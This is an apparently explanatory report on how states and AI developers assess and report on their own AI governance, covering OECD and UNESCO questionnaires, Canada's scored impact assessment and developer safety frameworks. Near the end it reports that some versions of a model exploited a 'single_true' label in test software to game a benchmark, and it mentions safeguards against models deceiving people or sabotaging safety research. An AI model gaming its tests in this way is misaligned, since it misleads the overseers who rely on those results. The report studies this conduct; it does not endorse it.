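# Self-assessment questionnaires as an oversight tool for states and AI developers

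## What self-assessment is and how it can go wrong

In a self-assessment, a state or company judges its own conduct or capacity against set questions or a standard of its own. In the oversight of artificial intelligence, governments fill in questionnaires about their laws and institutions, while AI developers write their own safety rules and then report on how they follow them. A typical item comes from the AI Policy Toolkit, a questionnaire for governments from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Under the heading "Redress mechanisms for AI systems", an official has to state whether the country has "legal or administrative mechanisms" through which people or organisations can "seek redress or remedy for harm caused by AI systems". The possible answers are "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" and "Yes / Implemented".

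Suppose officials in two countries both tick "Yes / Implemented". In one country, anybody harmed by an AI system may sue under ordinary negligence law, but the claimant has to show what the system did without any right to see its records, and nobody has yet won such a case. In the other, an ombudsman takes complaints free of charge, can order the system's operator to hand over its logs, rules within ninety days and publishes the rulings. Both answers are true, but the worksheet has no column for the name of the law, the number of complaints or the sums paid out, so a reader couldn't tell the two countries' forms apart. Similarly, a government that has searched its laws and found nothing ticks the first box, and so does one that never looked.

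More precise wording only partly helps. Another item in the same questionnaire, on data protection, covers whether the rules are "effectively implemented and enforced", which does address practice, but the official still decides what counts as effective.

A self-assessment is an official's own judgment, and the completed form becomes a self-report once the official publishes it or hands it to someone else. An outside check is any test of that self-report by someone other than its author, from reading the evidence to inspecting on site. An official may sincerely overrate the country's courts, or may tick "Yes" knowing that the answer is wrong. Better information can remedy the first problem but not the second.

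A self-report can be hard to distinguish from an outside check. When AI developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators carry out some of those tests, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention the evaluators only in general terms and give little detail on their methods. Readers of such a card are getting the developer's own account of an outside check, which is still a self-report.

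### Learning, comparison and accountability

How much the missing evidence matters depends on how the answers will be used. The OECD built its toolkit to help governments learn what they lack and what to do next. In the frequently asked questions for its *AI Policy Toolkit*, the OECD says that it will not score or rank countries, that answers stay private unless the respondent shares them, and that officials can change them at any time. The OECD's design notes, *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, explain that staff avoided numerical scales because these suggest a ranking, and describe the platform as "not intended as a compliance audit". When the toolkit is used for learning, an official who ticks "Yes" for a weak remedy does limited damage, because the people misled are mostly colleagues.

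Using the answers to compare countries sets a higher standard, because "Yes" has to mean the same thing in each country. The examples of the negligence suit and the ombudsman show how easily its meaning may differ.

Accountability demands even more, because somebody will use the answer to hold the respondent to it, for example by withholding money or imposing a fine. A Californian law, SB 53, works this way. Since January 2026, it has required major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and keep to them, and has forbidden misleading statements about compliance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A safety framework is a developer's own document on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A company can therefore lose money over a text it wrote about itself, but only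 if the text is specific enough for somebody to show that the company broke it.

A questionnaire's purpose can change without any change to its wording. The OECD expects development agencies to use the toolkit to shape their support for governments, and respondents can export their results or share a link to them. A ministry hoping for a grant or good press has reasons to slant its answers that it wouldn't have if the results were only for its own use.

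### The case for asking the respondent

Defenders of self-assessment point out that officials know which of their laws are enforced, and a developer knows how its staff use its models internally, while outsiders often cannot find out. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used public sources to document 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. When a developer does not volunteer the facts, even a diligent outside team has to leave gaps in its entries.

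Self-assessment can also be quick. The OECD estimates that an official who knows the national policies needs 15 to 30 minutes for each of the toolkit's six parts, or one and a half to three hours in total. Few outside checks could be done in that time, and a government with a handful of AI specialists may not be able to spare them for anything longer.

The exercise may also get people to talk to each other. The six parts roughly match the responsibilities of different ministries, which the OECD presents as a way to get them to work together. So far this is more a design aim than a finding. The OECD ran no formal end-to-end test before the first release, and ministries can also fill in their parts separately and merge the results by hand, which requires very little conversation. The evidence from companies is somewhat better. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng,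 Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of how people in industry handle "responsible AI", an umbrella term for fairness, transparency, safety and related concerns. It found that assessment tools could help technical and non-technical staff understand each other and agree faster when researchers had designed the tools with both groups.

For developers, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that having to describe its safeguards publicly gives a company a reason to adopt them and stick to them. Outsiders can point out gaps the company missed, and its board and safety staff get some assurance that management takes the matter seriously. Much of this depends on the disclosures being specific, however, and self-reports are often vague.

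### Five ways a self-report fails

Self-assessment fails most plainly when an organization reports something false. LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company with two US Navy contracts, had to rate its own cybersecurity on a scale from -203 to 110. In October 2021 it reported a perfect 110, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). In 2024, government assessors scored it at -170. The company agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly billed the Navy while out of compliance. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* notes that these are only allegations and that there has been no determination of liability. The two scores are more than two years apart, but the alleged noncompliance began in May 2021, before the company reported the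 110.

A developer can hide bad news without lying by saying nothing about it. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations specific to the agent. This concentration of blanks around safety is consistent with selective silence, but a company may also have run good tests and kept the results to itself, and a reader cannot tell which happened.

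Other self-reports are long but too vague to test. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as the company's first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards its own framework required against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI denies any violation. According to Nolan, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said a model needs these extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work for long stretches without human help. OpenAI believes that GPT-5.3-Codex cannot. At least one outside lawyer who read the documents found them unambiguous. Whichever reading is right, a company can hardly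 break a commitment if it can decide on launch day what the commitment means.

Respondents also report plans as if they had carried them out. In one OECD item, they report whether the national AI strategy defines "institutional responsibilities, timelines, and monitoring mechanisms". A new strategy with a timetable running to 2030 qualifies for "Yes / Implemented" before anyone has carried out any of it. Companies can likewise report internal rules as practice. In studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, Deng and colleagues found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

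The last failure is a narrowed scope, where the respondent answers truthfully about less than the reader supposes. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a data scientist who completed a system design template but skipped its sections on fairness and validation. If enough teams decide that the rules don't apply to their models, a company can honestly report that every model under review passed. OpenAI also narrows the scope by reading its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combine two properties.

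Outside inspection catches some of these problems better than others. Inspectors can refute a false score, and they can ask for proof that a planned body is now operating. Omissions and narrowed scope are harder to catch, because inspectors have to look for what the report leaves out. Inspection is almost useless against vague wording, because no finding would contradict it.

### Box-ticking and the gap between structure and work

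Only the first of these failures requires anyone to lie. Organisations can also fall into box-ticking, which means meeting the form of a reporting duty without the conduct that the form should show. Sociologists had described this pattern by 1977, when Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* distinguished an organisation's formal structure, such as its offices, programmes and policies, from its people's daily work. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of these structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, rather than because they coordinate the work, as the usual theory held. On their account, a personnel department or a safety programme brings an organisation legitimacy and resources whether or not it is useful.

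The shared beliefs cause trouble because they are general while the work is particular, and because some of them contradict each other. An organisation that tied its work tightly to the blueprint would only create a public record of its own inconsistencies. So it lets its work diverge from the blueprint, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Its goals become vague, and it measures activity instead of results: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Inspection becomes ceremonial. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and governments accept credentials at face value because that is more stable and certain than inspecting.

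On this account, decoupling should be most common where results are hard to measure, and few results seem harder to measure than a country's readiness to govern AI or a company's control over a catastrophe that has not happened. Meyer and Rowan thought promising reform was only a partial solution, since an organisation that does so admits its present arrangements are not good enough. A questionnaire with a box marked "Planned" makes that admission easier. This is not an accusation of fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff who believe in the official structure often make things work behind the scenes. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall, and their paper offers propositions for others to test.

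From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching, the environment and many other fields. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power traced this growth to political demands for accountability. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to the worry that an outside check can become one more form to complete. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) replies to critics by pointing to a later model of the audit trail as "a formative process", in which record-keeping helps to shape the organisation that does it.

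In work on AI, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) notes that decoupling can come from below as well as from the top, when employees have unclear mandates and conflicting incentives. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) makes an economic argument that box-ticking becomes the stable outcome when visible signals take fewer resources to produce than real reductions in harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that more rigid procedures can widen the gap between policy and practice. On this view, records improve safety when teams use them to work out problems, but do little when somebody fills them in afterwards.

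Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which AI practitioners feared that their reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, mostly because they lacked time and staff. However, Deng and colleagues also report that since 2023 more practitioners have described established procedures for fairness testing, and some now have performance targets that include documentation quality. Interviews were the main method in this literature, used in 106 of the 161 studies, so most of the evidence on box-ticking is itself self-reported.

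Nahar and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a single technology organisation in 2023. Staff largely ignored the assessment templates that a governance team had carefully prepared, and one team filled them in retrospectively, solely to demonstrate compliance to clients. The researchers then tested whether this indifference could be changed. They gave 29 practitioners, most with no special interest in responsible AI, stories of harm that a system like their own might cause. Those who read vivid and surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read plain ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The experiment measured attention during a study session, not whether anyone later changed a product.

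## How states assess and report on their own AI governance

On the OECD's question about redress, a government ticks the same box whether its citizens have a free ombudsman or only a negligence suit that nobody has ever won. A longer questionnaire from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, would probably separate the two. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) requires a country's team to name the law or policy on redress for harm from AI, describe its mechanisms and link to the text. The team must also say whether anyone has assessed how well the law works, and whether regulators or courts can request information about an AI system's inner workings. A country whose ombudsman can order an operator to hand over its logs can answer yes to that last question, while a country with only the negligence suit probably can't.

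UNESCO's readiness assessment is a structured review of whether a country has the laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure to govern and use AI. It grew out of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, and the assessment is voluntary. In a statement to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) put the number of participating countries at more than 70.

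### What UNESCO asks

The questionnaire has five parts, called "dimensions". The legal part covers the national AI strategy, data protection, data sharing, public procurement, freedom of information, due process, online speech and the digital skills of civil servants. The social and cultural part covers gaps in internet use between men and women and between urban and rural areas, along with public trust, the environment, health and indigenous languages. The science and education part covers research spending, publications and university courses. The economic part covers jobs, investment and exports, and the technical part covers broadband, electricity, data centres and the quality of official statistics.

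For most of the qualitative questions, the team first states whether the country has a law or policy on the subject and, if not, whether one is being prepared. It gives the name and a link so that an outsider can check the answer. It then answers narrower questions. There are ten about a national AI strategy, including whether it has a budget, a detailed implementation plan and a body in charge of carrying it out.

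One of UNESCO's follow-up questions, repeated 23 times on subjects from data protection to cloud computing, is whether anyone has assessed the policy's efficacy. The OECD's toolkit has no equivalent. A government can't answer this question by citing its laws, and even an honest "no" is useful to the reader. However, UNESCO only asks whether an assessment exists and where to find it, so a ministry's lenient review of its own programme would count as much as an auditor's report.

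The quantitative questions are less open to wishful answers, because UNESCO can fill in many of the numbers beforehand from public datasets and let the country update them. An official who wants to exaggerate broadband coverage, for example, has to overwrite an international figure. However, the numbers vary in quality. The cybersecurity score comes from a blog post by Comparitech, a website that reviews consumer software, and one of the two measures of AI talent is the number per head of "Kaggle grandmasters", people who hold the top rank on a site for data-science competitions. The economic part also defines an industry code inconsistently. In a question about companies' spending on AI services, a footnote explains code 62 as security and commodity brokers, but a little further on code 62.0 stands for computer programming, so two careful researchers could report on different industries.

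Public datasets may also contain governments' own reports about themselves. For questions about laws and strategies, UNESCO refers teams to the OECD's online repository of AI policies, to which governments can add entries. The repository includes a page on UNESCO's own text, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2026), which a national contact point added on 11 May 2026 and an OECD analyst updated six days later. A consultant who copies a policy description from the repository into a readiness report may therefore be repeating what the government said about itself.

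Teams also have some freedom in what they answer. UNESCO accepts that they may be unable to answer every question, provided that their answers cover each category, and it allows local data where the international dataset omits a country. This makes sense for a poor country with few statisticians, but it also lets a team skip an awkward question and still submit a complete report.

### Who writes the country report

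The methodology includes a sample work plan for UNESCO's field offices. UNESCO first secures high-level political support, so that ministries will cooperate, and at the same time sets up a national stakeholder team. Ideally the team includes UNESCO staff, the ministry responsible for AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and business. At a launch event, UNESCO trains the team and agrees a plan with it. A workshop halfway through deals with missing information, and UNESCO may go back to the senior officials for help with data that has proved hard to get. At a concluding workshop, a wider group comments on a draft report. UNESCO then publishes the final version on its online observatory, with a roadmap of the institutions that the country should build or strengthen.

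According to the main text of the methodology, this is more than self-assessment because an independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment, with support from the stakeholder team. The sample plan provides less independence. It says a local consultant "could be hired" to coordinate the team and consolidate what its members produce, which means the consultant would edit an assessment written by insiders.

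The government has several chances to soften the report, because it supplies much of the information, sits on the team, comments on the draft and helps design the roadmap. UNESCO also has reasons to be tactful, since it needs ministers' support during the work and wants them to act on the results. The methodology has no procedure for a disagreement between the consultant and a ministry, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the consultant's draft alongside the final report. An outside reader would therefore have trouble finding out whether a ministry had softened a particular report, though none of this is evidence that one has.

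The academics and campaigners on the team are the main safeguard, because they see the draft and can object, but how well this works depends on who is invited. In the Netherlands, two workshops in 2024 produced recommendations for the report. *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists the experts consulted. They came from three ministries, four universities, the main employers' federation, an AI coalition, TNO itself and a single civil-society group, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

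Funding creates less of a conflict of interest here than it might, because in many countries outside donors pay for the work rather than the government under review. According to UNESCO, the Patrick McGovern Foundation, an American charity, funded assessments in 15 countries, the Japanese government funded them in 24, and the European Commission funded a project in 18. A consultant on one of these projects isn't paid by the ministry that the report criticises, although a local researcher may well hope to work for that ministry later.

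UNESCO doesn't rank countries or give them an overall score, but it leaves room for comparing them on specific topics so that they can learn from each other. Others do give countries a grade, as TNO's headline shows. A UNESCO expert presented Uzbekistan's results during UNESCO's 2025 General Conference, which the country hosted. xs.uz's *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed* reported that the presentation highlighted the country's continuing "systematic reforms". It described the exercise as an evaluation of preparedness for adopting AI, although UNESCO designed it to find out whether a country can adopt AI ethically.

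Still, the assessments do report bad news. UNESCO cites findings that only 15% of South Africans have basic computing skills, against about 44% worldwide, that internet connectivity in Kenya reaches 17% in rural areas and 44% in towns, and that Indonesia spends 0.2% of its national income on research and development. A government can admit these weaknesses with fairly little political risk because they built up over decades, are already in the public statistics, and strengthen a request for aid. A finding that a named ministry was running an AI system in breach of the country's own privacy law would be better evidence of candour.

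### Chile, from answers to policy

Chile finished its assessment early enough to show what may follow the report. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023) has two sections. The first uses the questionnaire to describe the country's laws, institutions and social conditions, and the second summarises the concerns and priorities people raised in a national consultation. This is useful because readers can compare the official account with the public's concerns.

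According to UNESCO, the assessment found that Chilean ministries had major difficulty coordinating on data quality and sharing data quickly and securely. UNESCO blames this for several other gaps: Chile had no policies on AI and the environment, the public sector knew too little about governing technology, and there was little information on how technologies affected children, women and sexual minorities. A questionnaire can show that these gaps exist, but it can hardly show that one caused the others, since a country may also lack a policy on AI and the environment because no minister has asked for one.

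In May 2024, the Chilean government issued an updated national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI systems according to their risk. UNESCO hopes for this sequence, in which a country answers the questions, sees the gaps and then legislates. It's harder to tell how much the assessment contributed, because Chile had had a national AI policy since 2021, and the European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk, two months before the Chilean bill. To make a convincing case for the assessment's influence, someone would have to trace a particular gap from the report to the roadmap and then to a clause in the bill, and show that officials hadn't already been planning to close it.

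A second assessment could show whether a government had closed the gaps found in the first. UNESCO describes the process as cyclical and keeps the documents from the first round so that a later team can build on them. But the government has to request the re-evaluation, and a government that has done nothing with its roadmap has little reason to request one.

### Periodic reporting under the 2021 Recommendation

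Periodic reporting is meant to take the choice of timing away from states, which submit reports at set intervals on how they carry out an international instrument. When UNESCO's member states adopted the AI Recommendation, the agency's then head, Audrey Azoulay, promised that it would ask them "to report regularly on their progress and practices", according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

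The Recommendation's own provisions on monitoring are much looser than that. Paragraph 131 calls on states, according to their own conditions and constitutions, to monitor and evaluate their AI ethics policies "credibly and transparently", using both numbers and descriptions. It also lists ways UNESCO can help, including the readiness methodology and a method for judging whether policies work. Paragraph 132 calls for broad participation in monitoring, including by vulnerable people. Paragraph 133 adds indicators, targets and continuous monitoring in proportion to the risks, and accepts self-evaluations as one method. Paragraph 134 suggests bodies and tools that a state may wish to consider, such as an ethics commission, an AI ethics observatory or an assessment guide. None of these paragraphs sets a deadline for a national report, prescribes its form or names a recipient.

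The usual four-year interval comes from UNESCO's general rules. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024) describes a standard procedure, based on Article VIII of UNESCO's constitution, for instruments that have no monitoring mechanism of their own. For the three culture recommendations under this procedure, UNESCO consults member states every four years. A committee of its Executive Board then examines the results and passes them to the General Conference, which includes all member states. On the same timetable, the first reports on the AI Recommendation would have been due around 2025.

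No public count or summary of the AI reports from that first round is readily available. There is one for the Recommendation on Open Science, which states also adopted in November 2021. UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025) counted reports from 77 countries by June 2025, or about 40% of the membership. Some countries described better coordination and new national platforms, while others mentioned low awareness, fragmented systems and trouble reforming how they assess research.

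Forty per cent is a respectable figure by UNESCO's standards. In the latest round that Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders examined, 35% of member states reported on the recommendation on the status of artists, 36% on the one on historic cities and 21% on the one on museums. The culture conventions, which are binding on the states that join them, had reporting rates between 44% and 99%. Legal force probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because UNESCO also spends far more on helping states report under some of the conventions. The convention on intangible heritage had a training programme that moved from region to region over five years, and its reporting rate was 94% among the regions due to report so far. The museums recommendation had no training budget, and its rate fell from 29% in the previous round to 21%.

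Countries that do report put a lot of work into it. In a survey answered by 110 countries, Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders found that a median of ten people contributed to a country's reporting, and in some countries as many as 300. The results were still often disappointing. The ten outside experts who analysed the reports for UNESCO complained that many answers came without sources and that yes-or-no questions left countries no room to explain. Some countries changed their answers between rounds without explanation. Some questionnaires lacked standard definitions of terms such as "museum" or "NGO", and some questions meant different things in English and French.

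UNESCO's staff can do little about a doubtful answer because they have no mandate to verify the reports. Many of the people who fill in the reports would like them checked. Half of the survey's 216 respondents favoured review by expert bodies, and only 16% thought verification was unnecessary. Some added that more thorough validation would encourage them to compare the data with those from other conventions and platforms. At the time, fewer than a quarter used any of the websites where UNESCO publishes the results, and the governing bodies spent little time discussing the results.

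The weaknesses in these culture questionnaires come from asking governments closed questions about themselves, often without requiring evidence or making anyone responsible for checking the answers. They have little to do with culture, so they could also affect questionnaires about AI, although UNESCO may have written better questions for AI. Definitions may well be a bigger problem for AI, since officials in two countries are more likely to agree on what a museum is than on what counts as an AI system.

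### The OECD's toolkit

States complete the OECD's toolkit almost entirely by ticking boxes, which spares them the burden of writing a long report. The worksheet has 85 questions in six parts: 21 on governance and institutions, 13 on research and investment, ten on energy and computing power, 13 on data, ten on adoption and 18 on education and skills. Most therefore concern acquiring and using AI rather than controlling it. A country with generous research grants, plenty of specialised chips and good university courses could tick "Yes / Implemented" dozens of times even if it had no body overseeing AI in the private sector.

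The OECD's toolkit, which is three years newer than UNESCO's questionnaire, covers some risks that UNESCO left out. The OECD asks about national requirements for reporting AI incidents, ways of identifying systems that threaten national security, and safeguards for AI agents. The toolkit also has some practical questions, such as whether public institutions can routinely link each other's data "in practice". UNESCO's questionnaire has more detailed questions about the laws it covers, including any that provide for monitoring harm from AI systems, but none about a national duty to report incidents.

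A journalist or donor who compared countries by adding up the ticks for "Yes" in the toolkit would get misleading totals. "Yes" is the desirable answer to most of the questions, but one question is about legal barriers that keep companies from using cloud computing, such as rules that data must stay in the country. A government with heavy restrictions would tick "Yes / Implemented" for that question. The question just before it is about access to the cloud "without significant market access barriers", where "Yes" is the desirable answer. Subsidised computing power appears in two parts of the worksheet, so the same grant scheme can earn two ticks.

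Another question groups together international commitments of very different weight. A country ticks "Yes" if it has signed a legally binding instrument, a voluntary initiative or a non-binding declaration, so a summit communiqué that imposes no duties counts the same as a treaty.

### A treaty with a duty to report

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened such a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties, where the treaty's member governments meet, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report must describe what the state has done about AI used by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf, and how it deals with AI risks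 from other private companies.

The convention's reporting duty is firmer than the one in UNESCO's Recommendation. It sets a deadline for the first report and names the recipient, and a state that fails to report breaks a legal obligation. However, the duty applies only to states that ratify the convention, not to those that only sign it, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

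The convention leaves the format of the reports and the procedure for handling them to the Conference of the Parties, so how much readers can learn will depend on whether it requires statistics and court cases or accepts a few pages of prose. The governments making that decision must write the same reports themselves, which gives them some reason to keep the requirements light. Article 26 also requires each party to have independent mechanisms for overseeing compliance, with the powers and expertise they need. An oversight body of this kind could publicly contradict its government's report, as national human rights institutions sometimes do under other treaties.

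### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada uses self-assessment to decide which safeguards a particular system needs. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment first and publish the result. The department answers the questions itself, and a fixed rule converts its answers into one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards required.

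Answers about risk, such as how vulnerable the people affected are and how easily someone could reverse the decision, add up to a raw impact score. Answers about precautions, such as consultation, bias testing and routes of appeal, add up to a mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score does not change. A final score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

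Suppose a department plans to use software to decide applications for a disability benefit, and its risk answers score 56% of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III. If the department has 79% of the mitigation points, the system stays in Level III. If it has 80%, the risk score falls to 0.85 × 56%, or 47.6%, and the system drops to Level II. A human must make the final decision at Level III, while the software may decide by itself at Level II.

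A scoring rule like this has advantages over a worksheet with four boxes because anyone can recalculate the result from the published answers, and departments that give the same answers get the same safeguards. But officials can also see exactly how much each answer is worth. A team with 79% of the mitigation points needs only a little more to avoid hiring caseworkers, and many of the mitigation questions are about whether the department has a documented process, which it can write in an afternoon. A department gets the points for having a process to test data for bias regardless of what the test finds.

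The threshold can also benefit applicants, who are better off with a working appeals route even if the department set it up to reach 80%. But the formula gives the same credit to a route that exists only in a manual, so someone outside the project has to check whether it works. From Level II upwards, the directive requires experts to review the system, and publishing the answers allows journalists and researchers to challenge them.

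### Scores from outsiders and the missing evaluations

Outside organizations can also assess governments. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes a Government AI Readiness Index, whose 2024 edition scored 188 governments on 40 indicators drawn from desk research and existing datasets. This approach means one set of analysts can apply the same definitions to every country. The index also covers countries that would never volunteer for an assessment, and governments can't edit results they dislike.

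Outsiders have this independence, but they rely on what a government has published. The index gives credit for a published AI strategy, so a country can improve its position by issuing one, whether or not any ministry follows it. UNESCO's consultant, who has access to officials and a workshop full of local critics, is more likely to learn that the strategy has no budget, but is also easier for the government to pressure. Rankings also tempt governments to publish documents for the sake of a better position, because a high rank makes a good headline and publishing a document is faster than building a competent regulator.

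Neither method helps much if nobody has checked whether the policies work. In *Building Trust in AI* (2023), Susan Aaronson, a researcher at George Washington University, found that governments had evaluated only four of the 814 AI programmes they had reported to the OECD's repository.

That figure is only as complete as the repository, which depends partly on officials with other duties. A government may have evaluated a programme without telling the OECD, and many programmes were probably too new to have results. But even if the true number were ten times higher, 95% of the programmes would still lack an evaluation. An official filling in UNESCO's questionnaire would then have to answer "no" to most of the 23 questions about efficacy. For the same reason, an official who ticks "Yes / Implemented" for the OECD can be honest and still not know whether the policy has made any difference.

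## Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks written by AI developers

AI developers mostly write their own self-assessment questions, whereas a ministry that fills in a UNESCO or OECD questionnaire answers questions written by others. Developers assess themselves through voluntary commitments, which are public promises not required by law, and through their safety frameworks. Governments helped shape the commitments of 2023 and 2024 but left each company to decide which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them, and what result would be bad enough to hold a model back.

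### The promises made in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming
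- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained system, from hackers and insiders
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws
- develop ways, such as watermarks, to tell people when sound or pictures come from an AI system
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and what people should not use them for
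- prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change

Outsiders can check some of these commitments far more easily than others. They can see whether a company has published a report on a new model. But nobody can show that a company has failed to "prioritise" research, because the text sets no budget or baseline. The public may learn how well a company guards its model weights only after somebody steals them. The text also names no body to receive reports or rule on breaches.

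The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made some of them compulsory by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has passed no comparable law since. The commitments therefore still stand on their own terms, but outside researchers, who later graded the companies on them, have done most of the tracking.

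The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics were involved.

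At least 12 of the 20 companies (60%) had published a framework by the end of 2025. By comparison, 40% of UNESCO's members reported on open science, although the companies could choose most of the contents of their frameworks. Some companies were late, including xAI, which issued a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months but published it after about six.

It proved harder to establish whether a company had kept to its framework than whether it had published one. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but not publishing safety information until weeks later. Google had explained the delay by calling the March release experimental. If a company can call a publicly available model experimental, it can decide for itself when its duty to report begins.

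### What a safety framework contains

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. In each area, it sets a "High" threshold for abilities that greatly increase an existing danger and a "Critical" threshold for abilities that create a new kind of danger. A model reaches the High threshold in the first area, for instance, if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat.

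OpenAI tracks a risk this closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These criteria focus staff on catastrophes but leave out harms that build up slowly, however large they become.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar design. Its thresholds are called "Critical Capability Levels", and lower alert thresholds are meant to give warning before a model reaches them. Anthropic's policy used to have this design too, with "AI Safety Levels" that tied stronger abilities to stricter safeguards. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) instead begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals and rules for regular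 "Risk Reports". The old levels now appear in an appendix.

OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and compares the scores with "indicative thresholds" that it chose beforehand. It can also run slower studies, such as trials with human experts. The final determination "reflects holistic judgment", so it doesn't depend on the scores alone.

The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much discretion this leaves. Astra, the company's most capable released model at the time, scored above the High threshold on three of four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI suspected that two of these had become too easy to be informative, but as a precaution it treated the model as High. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of the four tests for the Critical level. It came closest on a test of predicting which variants of a virus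 shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI had set that threshold "preliminarily" with advice from inside and outside the company, and Astra would have crossed it if it had been set at 0.5.

Three of the four Critical tests were new. OpenAI acknowledged that it was difficult to set a threshold for them and surveyed 14 outside experts to help. It also gave reasons for dropping two older tests. In one, a label in the test software included the phrase "single_true", and some versions of the model had used it to work out how many correct answers to look for. A company that writes its own tests can drop an inconvenient one, so it matters that OpenAI published the old results and the flaw.

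Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, when a model crosses the High threshold, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. The framework has long tables of possible measures, such as training a model to refuse requests, monitoring its users and restricting its access to the internet, but OpenAI warns against treating them as a checklist. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found this version clearer than the old one but not "much of a commitment", because the parts on safeguards don't say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

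A framework's layout can also affect how its commitments are read. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that Nolan reported, OpenAI relied on the condition about long-range autonomy. The framework states this condition in the column describing the risk, but not in the next column, which lists the required safeguards and includes protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use. This favours the watchdog's reading, though OpenAI can reply that a safeguard makes sense only where the risk exists.

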